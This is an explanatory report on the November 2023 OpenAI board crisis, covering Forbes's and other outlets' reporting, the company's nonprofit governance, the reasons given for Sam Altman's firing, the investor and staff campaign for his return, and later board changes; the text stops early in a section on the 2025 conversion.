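# Rashi Shrivastava and Forbes's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

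## Who reported the story at Forbes, and how OpenAI was governed

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors announced that he had not been candid with them but gave no example. Investors objected, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats as part of the deal.

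Readers needed to understand OpenAI's nonprofit governance to follow this story, a subject business magazines do not usually have to explain. OpenAI's founders had set the organisation up so that the directors of a nonprofit could overrule the business's investors. In November 2023 the directors used that power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job in less than a week.

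Forbes, the American business magazine, covered the crisis as it unfolded. Rashi Shrivastava writes about artificial intelligence for Forbes, but no confirmed byline connects Shrivastava to any of its stories on the firing, so it is safer to credit the reporting to the magazine. Richard Nieva wrote the Forbes story on the resignation of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and Altman's closest ally on the board. Two other Forbes stories have unconfirmed authorship. "These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman" was about the directors, most of whom were little known outside the technology industry, and "OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO" was about the campaign against them. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), a round-up dated 18 November, the day after the firing, included the story about the investors.

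Oreskovic was writing for Fortune, a separate magazine easily confused with Forbes. Fortune ran its own stories on the crisis as well as others from Bloomberg and the Associated Press, and much of the hour-by-hour record comes from these stories.

### The nonprofit and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., and so had no shareholders. Its purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

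Building such systems turned out to need far more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment, called a "capped-profit company". Investors could share in its profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that limit was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for the first round of investors at 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million.

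By 2023, the board ran the nonprofit, which owned and controlled a for-profit company. That company controlled both a holding company, in which employees and investors had their stakes, and OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft owned a minority stake in it.

Ownership and control of OpenAI were separate. Employees and investors, through the holding company, had a claim on most of the capped profits, but the nonprofit controlled the business. Investors could not elect or replace the directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and nobody outside the board could remove them.

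Microsoft is the clearest case. It had committed some $10 billion in cash and computing credits, but it had no seat on the board and got very little notice of the firing. The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s back*, which carried a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, listed three investment firms in the same position: Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global. All of them wanted Altman back but had no director to argue for his return.

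In *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, published on the afternoon of the firing, Robison (2023) called OpenAI a $29 billion startup. That figure was out of date, since investors were valuing the company at about $80 billion by October.

Under this structure, the directors were responsible for the charity's mission. A fall in the value of the investors' stakes was not in itself a reason for them to keep a chief executive they no longer trusted. OpenAI's founders had meant the board to be able to ignore such a loss, though doing so would get a director of an ordinary technology company into serious trouble.

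The board had formal authority over the company, but the company depended on Microsoft's computers and about 770 employees, and no bylaw could oblige them to stay. Investors, who had no vote, could still encourage Altman and his colleagues to rebuild the business elsewhere.

### Six directors and four votes

The board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

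OpenAI's bylaws dated from January 2016, when the organisation was a month old and had no investors. They let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting, as long as the majority consented in writing. The board had six directors, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner formed a majority of four.

The four directors needed every vote, because without Sutskever the three outside directors would have tied three to three. Four votes would not have been enough at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members and a majority was five. Three directors left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, also a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining directors did not replace them. No one can know how any of the three would have voted, but the four would have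 had to persuade at least one of them without Altman finding out.

The board's decision on 17 November had two parts, which the coverage tended to treat as one. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive, as it could any senior officer, and it also removed him from the board under the bylaw on removing directors. OpenAI's statement covered both. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post from the same day, quoted the passage on Brockman, who would be "stepping down as chairman of the board" but keeping his job at the company. The statement disclosed so little that the blogger could not tell whether Brockman was involved in whatever Altman had done or had simply disagreed with the other four directors.

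Brockman responded to it that evening. He said that Altman and the rest of the board had met by video at noon without inviting him, although he was chairman (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, Associated Press). In a separate call afterwards, Sutskever told him what had happened. By then Brockman had also lost his board seat, and he resigned from the company within hours.

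The bylaws required neither notice nor a meeting, and the four directors had enough votes to act. Leaving out the chairman looks underhand, but the phrases "going rogue" and "boardroom coup", which appeared in headlines the next day, are hard to defend as descriptions of the procedure. Whether the four used their power wisely or for good reasons is a separate question.

Removing Altman and Brockman left the board with four members, so three votes made a majority. When Sutskever changed sides on 20 November and signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him. Altman's supporters had no formal way to force the three out and needed them to agree to leave.

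### Chronology, 17 to 29 November 2023

Times are Pacific, the time zone of OpenAI's headquarters. Some accounts date Altman's return to 21 November and others to 22 November because the announcement came late in the evening in San Francisco, after midnight in New York.

- **17 November, about noon:** The board fires Altman on a video call, having told him five to ten minutes beforehand.
- **17 November, about half an hour later:** OpenAI announces the decision and names Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, interim chief executive.
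- **17 November, evening:** Brockman resigns, as do three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.
- **18 November:** The board reportedly agrees in principle to resign and bring Altman back, then lets the deadline for a deal pass.
- **19 November, midday:** Altman and Brockman are at OpenAI's headquarters for talks, which stall over the board's role and membership, according to unnamed people in a Bloomberg story that Fortune (2023) republished.
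- **19 November, evening:** The board appoints Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, in place of Murati, who had joined the effort to reinstate Altman.
- **19 November, shortly before midnight:** Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.
- **20 November:** Employees publish the staff letter, which some 745 of them eventually sign.
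- **20 November, afternoon:** Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s meltdown*, counts three chief executives in as many days and describes Altman as having left to start a rival.
- **21 November, late evening:** OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return, with Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joining the board, as Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported.
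- **22 November:** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says the changes to the board have "encouraged" him.
- **29 November:** Altman formally resumes the post, according to Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

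## Why the board fired Altman, according to statements, testimony and reviews

Nearly all the evidence since the week of the firing suggests that the directors removed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including about the company's safety checks. People still confuse this explanation with another that also took hold in November 2023, that the directors feared a dangerous AI system and fired him to stop or slow it. Both explanations involve safety, but the directors could have lost trust in Altman without fearing a dangerous system. If directors cannot find out whether a safety review took place, they have a problem even if the product turns out to be harmless.

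### What the board and the company said in the first week

The directors' only accusation on 17 November was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered their work. The Quint quoted them as saying they had reached this view through a "deliberative review process". They gave no example, and Fortune still described the cause as unclear the next day.

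Forbes had little more information about why the board fired Altman. Its 18 November story, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman*, called the firing "a shock development" and opened with investors' plans to reverse it. Investors were talking to reporters that weekend and the directors were not, so the available news was about the campaign to reinstate him.

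A dispute over safety was the obvious guess at why the board fired Altman. The Information, a technology news site, reported that day that OpenAI employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, told a staff meeting that the firing was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Listeners could easily take him to mean that Altman had endangered that mission.

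Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, were both in a position to ask the directors why they had fired Altman. Lightcap told staff in a memo on 18 November that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Shear wrote on 20 November that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

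Both men heard this second-hand. Lightcap wanted Altman back, and a memo clearing the company of wrongdoing helped that cause. Shear's account is more credible because the directors had chosen him and he had argued publicly for slowing AI development, so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive. But he too had apparently heard a reason without seeing proof. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Staff were also complaining that they had never seen any.

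### The Q* letter

The best-known support for the danger theory is a Reuters report from 22 November, after the deal for Altman's return. Citing two unnamed people, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources connected the letter with a project called Q*, which could solve some schoolchild-level mathematics problems. They described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances.

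Reuters had not seen the letter, and the people who wrote it did not respond to questions. The Verge, a technology news site, then quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing, contradicting Reuters's anonymous sources. The Q* project was real and led to o1, a model that works through problems step by step, which OpenAI released to the public in September 2024. But the project's importance isn't evidence that the four directors fired Altman over it, and three of them later gave other reasons under oath.

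### Toner's accounts and the WilmerHale review

Helen Toner was the first of the four to say much in public. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, she said the directors had lost trust in Altman but would not go into detail. She gave details in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, accusing him of withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying outright to the board.

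Her examples vary in strength. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified similarly in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis has ties to Elon Musk, who was suing Altman when she testified. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Still, the two directors agree on this point, though they later ended up on different sides of OpenAI's disputes.

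Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI responded that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Toner's most serious charge, on which she gave the least detail, was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had.

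The last example concerned Toner herself. In October 2023 she co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his questioning under oath on 1 October 2025, Sutskever called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and said that at one point he had supported asking her to leave. Altman therefore had a respectable argument for removing her, but Sutskever did not say whether Altman had misrepresented colleagues to win it.

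Altman replied in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, the board's chair by then, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and cited the WilmerHale review.

OpenAI had published a summary of that review on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. They found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in the relationship between the board and Altman and a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without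 giving Altman a chance to respond.

This is strong evidence against the danger theory but much weaker evidence against Toner's account, although Taylor used it that way. The published findings do not rule out that the board lost trust in Altman because of what he said about safety procedures, even if it did not think any product was unsafe.

Toner and Tasha McCauley objected in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics and had not released the investigators' report to employees, the press or the public. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell which of the alleged deceptions the lawyers examined or whether they found the allegations credible. Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a finding that let him stay. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt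 their independence, but that he had not been involved closely enough in the review to judge it.

### Sutskever's memo and the New Yorker dossier

Much more detail came out through a lawsuit over a separate dispute. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. He also had a competing AI company, xAI. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they questioned the people who had fired him.

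Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner using a form of disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He did not send him the memo because he expected Altman to find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

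Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures of three directors during 2023 produced that majority. He also said he gathered the screenshots after talking to the outside directors, at their request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at trial to having collected evidence throughout a year. In both accounts his grievance was long-standing by November 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden alarm over a research breakthrough.

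Most of the incidents in the memo were about management. For example, Sutskever counted it as lying that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, a former research leader who now runs Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to take charge of all OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

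The memo's weakness is its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has since denied that the firm fired Altman. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several named employees, but he did not know of the directors ever discussing this. He said it had not occurred to him to approach the employees himself.

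He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His account is consistent with WilmerHale's findings but hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the board's statement. The directors had deliberated for weeks but investigated very little.

Sutskever had a financial reason not to damage OpenAI. He told the trial in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Even so, he mostly didn't soften his account of Altman, although he conceded how little he had checked. But he was also defending his own decision, and he now runs a competing AI company.

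The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on 6 April 2026, shortly before the trial. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reported that the investigation described a dossier of roughly 70 pages on Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever had compiled for fellow directors in the autumn of 2023. Sutskever had testified to a separate memo about Brockman, so the 70 pages probably combine that memo with the one about Altman. If so, much of the dossier is evidence he had already described under oath, with the same dependence on Murati, and should not be counted twice.

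Farrow and Marantz also drew on more than 100 interviews and on memos by Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's memos are a separate source, but he left OpenAI about three years before the firing and has since built a competitor. The jury did not hear about the article. Tech Brew reported that the judge stopped Musk's lawyer Steven Molo when he tried to raise it.

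### What Altman said about safety reviews

One episode in Sutskever's memo bears directly on both explanations. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

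In Sutskever's version, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, and the lawyer was Jason Kwon, a senior executive. Sutskever admitted he had never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

At the trial, Molo went further, claiming that Altman had released the model without any safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But he was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his opinion isn't evidence for them. Murati's sworn evidence supports a narrower charge, that Altman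 misreported legal advice to the executive responsible for the technology.

Murati was not a director, and the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour with the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book on Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which describes an incident that fits this accusation more closely. According to the book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, and it may be that none of those insiders thought the other two enhancements were dangerous. If the account is right, though, it gives the kind of detail that Toner's podcast interview lacked.

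The former directors described their reasons at the trial in much the same terms. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In the fuller version in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also cited complaints from two members of his management team and his "manipulation of board processes".

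McCauley came closest to linking the two explanations, distrust of Altman and concern about AI safety. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that the board was unsure it had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She was worried about future systems and whether the board would be told the truth about them.

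OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy suggested a different motive during Sutskever's deposition. She asked about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled a proposal, made the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He thought Toner had been the most supportive of the directors, and said the talks were very brief. The motive Eddy suggested explains little about why all four directors voted to fire Altman, because the proposal came after the vote and Sutskever, who had pressed for the dismissal, was "very unhappy" about a merger.

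Murati's testimony is the hardest to fit with either side's case. She told the court that Altman was at times deceptive and was "creating chaos", and her screenshots had provided much of the case against him. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and in November 2023 she pressed the directors to justify firing him more fully because she feared the company would collapse. She now runs a competing start-up, which might bias her criticism of him but hardly explains why she defended his job.

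Altman denied the central charge under oath. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings". He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had told him little beyond the claim about candour, according to Quartz (2026). Murati and Shear also complained about the lack of explanation. Altman's denial is harder to test because it concerns his intentions, and several of the disputed conversations are known mainly from the participants' memories.

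On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board.

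## How investors and staff pressed for Altman's return, according to unnamed sources and a public letter

On 18 November 2023, the day after the firing, Forbes reported that investors were discussing how to put Altman back in charge. Four unnamed sources said that venture capital firms with stakes in OpenAI's business had talked about working with Microsoft and senior employees. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, one source said Altman's supporters would make life "untenable" for the remaining directors and for Mira Murati, the acting chief executive, through a mass revolt of senior researchers, Microsoft's refusal to provide cloud computing credits and a possible lawsuit from investors. According to the source, OpenAI would then have to take Altman back, and Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who had supposedly pushed for the firing, would probably leave.

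If that took too long, two sources said, Altman and Greg Brockman would raise money for a new start-up, which one source called "Newco". Forbes wrote that it was unclear whether the investors could apply enough pressure, or apply it fast enough to keep Altman interested.

The details of the plan thus came from one person, but Oreskovic's summary for Fortune attributed the threats over lawsuits and computing to "multiple anonymous sources". It also left out the researchers' revolt, which turned out to matter most.

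Bloomberg followed with a similar story, which NDTV republished. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Thrive Capital, the largest investor after Microsoft, was talking to Microsoft about reinstating Altman, and that Tiger Global had joined the campaign. Bloomberg credited Forbes and The Verge with reporting some of the details first. Its story supports Forbes's claim that a campaign existed, though Bloomberg and Forbes may have talked to some of the same people. Bloomberg did not mention a lawsuit or withheld credits.

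### What the investors had bought

Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that most of the venture capital firms involved had bought in through a tender offer in April 2023. In a tender offer, outside investors buy existing holdings from staff and earlier backers, so the money goes to the sellers rather than the company. The firms paid $300 million, about 1 per cent of the company's $29 billion valuation, for a right to part of its capped profits, but they got no control.

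The investors also had no further payments to OpenAI that they could hold back, but one of them, Thrive, could still withhold money meant for its employees. Thrive was leading another tender offer, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let staff sell shares at nearly three times the April price. According to Bloomberg, Thrive had not yet wired the money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) noted on 19 November, a day before the staff letter, that if investors threatened to pull out, employees would have a financial reason to leave, or at least to threaten to.

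Microsoft was in a much stronger position. It had committed $13 billion directly to OpenAI since 2019, but *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that Microsoft had wired only a small part of the latest and largest commitment. Much of the rest was to come as cloud computing. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. It ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, and chips were too scarce for it to move elsewhere quickly. Kahn argued that if Microsoft broke the agreement, it could seriously damage OpenAI before OpenAI's lawyers got to court.

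Microsoft's formal rights were much weaker. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents filed in Musk's lawsuit and found that Microsoft could in effect veto mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, none of which involves choosing a chief executive.

### What came of the plan

The revolt had begun before Forbes published. Three senior researchers had resigned on the Friday night, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Forbes's source may have been describing a revolt already under way rather than one investors could start. The source also underestimated the revolt, which spread from senior researchers to nearly the whole company.

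There is no sign that Microsoft withheld cloud credits. On the day of the firing, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, promised to stand by the partnership and by Murati. In private, Microsoft's executives were considering three plans, The New Yorker later reported, according to The Statesman. Plan A was to support Murati and ask the board to reverse or explain its decision. Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage to restore Altman and replace directors, and Plan C was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues. Plan B is close to what Forbes's source described, so the source seems to have known roughly what Microsoft's options were.

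Microsoft's Plan C was to absorb OpenAI's staff into a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Its lawyers had the papers ready by the evening of 18 November, and the company estimated that hiring the staff and matching their pay and unvested stakes would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella announced the offer late the next night, after the talks on Altman's return had failed. He said in a deposition that the plan was "definitely not my preferred thing".

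Microsoft let OpenAI keep using its computing power and offered OpenAI's employees jobs. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that this "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Staff could now leave together and still have work, which made their threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

Nadella described his motive differently. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he told the court that he wanted to keep the team from starting a new company or joining a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He also said he was trying to help the board get control of its own employees. Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to engineer a coup, so Nadella had good reason to play down the pressure. But he may have meant what he said and still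 have forced the directors to act. Toner is the better witness to the offer's effect because she was one of the people it put pressure on.

The offer also divided the alliance that Forbes had described. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early backer, had said publicly that he was prepared to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. If they joined Microsoft instead, investors would have no new company to fund, only profit rights in a business its staff were abandoning. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought the venture capitalists were perhaps the biggest losers. Nadella said he would support Altman at OpenAI or Microsoft, so by Monday 20 November the venture firms needed Altman reinstated far more than Microsoft did.

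Some investors were still considering a lawsuit that day. Mathews's sources expected several firms to contribute to one but could not say what it would allege. In the Reuters story *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, the law professor Paul Weitzel said investors would have a "weak case", since the law gives directors wide latitude even for decisions that backfire. Minor Myers, another law professor, said the staff had more leverage than the investors, because OpenAI's structure left nobody quite in the position of an injured shareholder.

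Investors probably never filed the suit. GeekWire's account does not mention one, and Altman's return the following night removed the reason for it. The threat may have added to the directors' worries, but Toner reportedly said they gave way because of Microsoft and the staff.

Forbes's source was half right about which directors would leave. Sutskever lost his board seat in the settlement, though he stayed at the company until May 2024. Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November that D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Toner and Tasha McCauley, whom the quoted passage did not name, both left the board.

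### What the staff letter said

The employees' letter to the board of 20 November, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed in full, demanded that all the directors resign. It also called on the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd had left the board earlier that year. If the board refused, the signatories might resign and join Microsoft, which had assured them that there were jobs for everyone.

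The letter's signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and then that they would take this step "imminently". Signing therefore threatened resignation without committing anyone to it.

Most of the letter is about the directors' competence. The signatories complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They did not say that Altman had been honest with the board. They also reported that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That statement is defensible given the directors' duty to the charity, but it was alarming for the business's employees to hear, and most of them heard it second-hand.

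The letter gathered signatures quickly. Neowin counted nearly 500, and Shontell reported more than 500 at about 8.40 in the morning in San Francisco. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* put the number above 700. By the end of the day it was 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. A few false names would make little difference to a majority of that size.

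Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, also wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or her source. If she was right, the staff revolt and the investors' campaign were more connected than they looked. That would not mean investors had manufactured the revolt, since help with the wording does not explain why 747 people signed the letter.

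### Why they signed

Many of the staff were loyal to Altman, as Scott reported from the first weekend. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the public letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

But people could sign the letter without much faith in Altman. Sutskever and Murati, who had supplied most of the case against him, both signed. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Murati feared a collapse too. Staff had also pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, the Financial Times reported. If the two people who knew the allegations best could sign out of fear for the company, others could have signed without forming any view of Altman's honesty.

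Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The $86 billion tender offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and Shontell considered it "as good as dead" without him. Long-serving employees could have lost a very large sum. They risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had promised them jobs and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who came to him. The total number of signatures can't separate the financial motive from the others, because employees who admired Altman, feared for the company or wanted to sell shares would all have signed. A breakdown of the signatories by how much they stood to sell might help.

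The evidence that employees signed out of fear of retaliation is only circumstantial. Once two-thirds of the company had signed, a missing name might have been noticeable, and the signatories were demanding the return of Altman, who would then be running the company. That could have influenced later signers more than the first few hundred. This is still a guess about people's private reasons, as is any explanation of why 23 employees didn't sign.

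### What the unnamed sources could know

Most of the people briefing reporters that weekend wanted Altman back, and some had a great deal of money at stake. Such sources are much more reliable about their own plans than about what Microsoft would do or how the directors would respond. If an investor says that investors are discussing a lawsuit, at least one of them probably is. But Forbes's source was wrong about the cloud credits and about D'Angelo.

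They also had a reason to talk to Forbes, since a threat only works if its target hears about it. Describing the plan helped carry it out. The same is true of the investor who told the Financial Times that legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow". Both statements may have been true, but they are best read as negotiating moves as well as news.

The passage Slashdot quoted from Forbes includes nothing from the directors. Forbes may have asked them for comment, and OpenAI was declining to comment to Bloomberg at the time. But the passage presents the firing as a problem for investors to solve and does not suggest why four directors might have thought it right. Reporters were able to learn something about the board's position. By Monday, a person with direct knowledge of the talks had told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether the staff would really quit.

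## How OpenAI's governance changed, according to company and government records

In the part of Forbes's 18 November story that Slashdot quoted, a source predicted which directors would leave if Altman came back, but did not suggest that OpenAI would change the powers they had just used to dismiss him. The directors changed within days of the firing, but OpenAI left those powers in place for nearly two years. The nonprofit kept full control of the business until October 2025, when OpenAI converted the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

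### The settlement and the later boards

When Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced a "new initial board" of three: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Greg Brockman, who had sat on the old board, got no seats, and Altman accepted an independent inquiry, which became the WilmerHale review. He could not count on the new board's support. D'Angelo had voted to fire him, though Taylor was one of two directors staff had suggested in their letter.

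*Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) reports that Altman told staff the three directors would recruit more members, improve the governance structure and oversee the inquiry. Microsoft also got a non-voting observer on the board. Satya Nadella had told CNBC during the crisis that OpenAI's governance needed to change, and he called the new board a "first essential step", The Nightly reported. An observer might not have helped Microsoft much on 17 November, because the directors could remove Altman without a meeting. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI.

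Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The news story *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board of directors* described this as "fully reversing" the shake-up, which was true of Altman's position, but Brockman and the three directors who had left didn't get their seats back.

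In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee the safety of his own company's work. Roth described him as the committee's leader in *OpenAI has a new safety team*, although OpenAI had named Taylor as chair. By September Altman had left the committee, The Verge reported, and OpenAI had made it an independent body with power to delay model releases. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

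### What the 2025 conversion changed

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers over the company and would have worked on health care, education and science.

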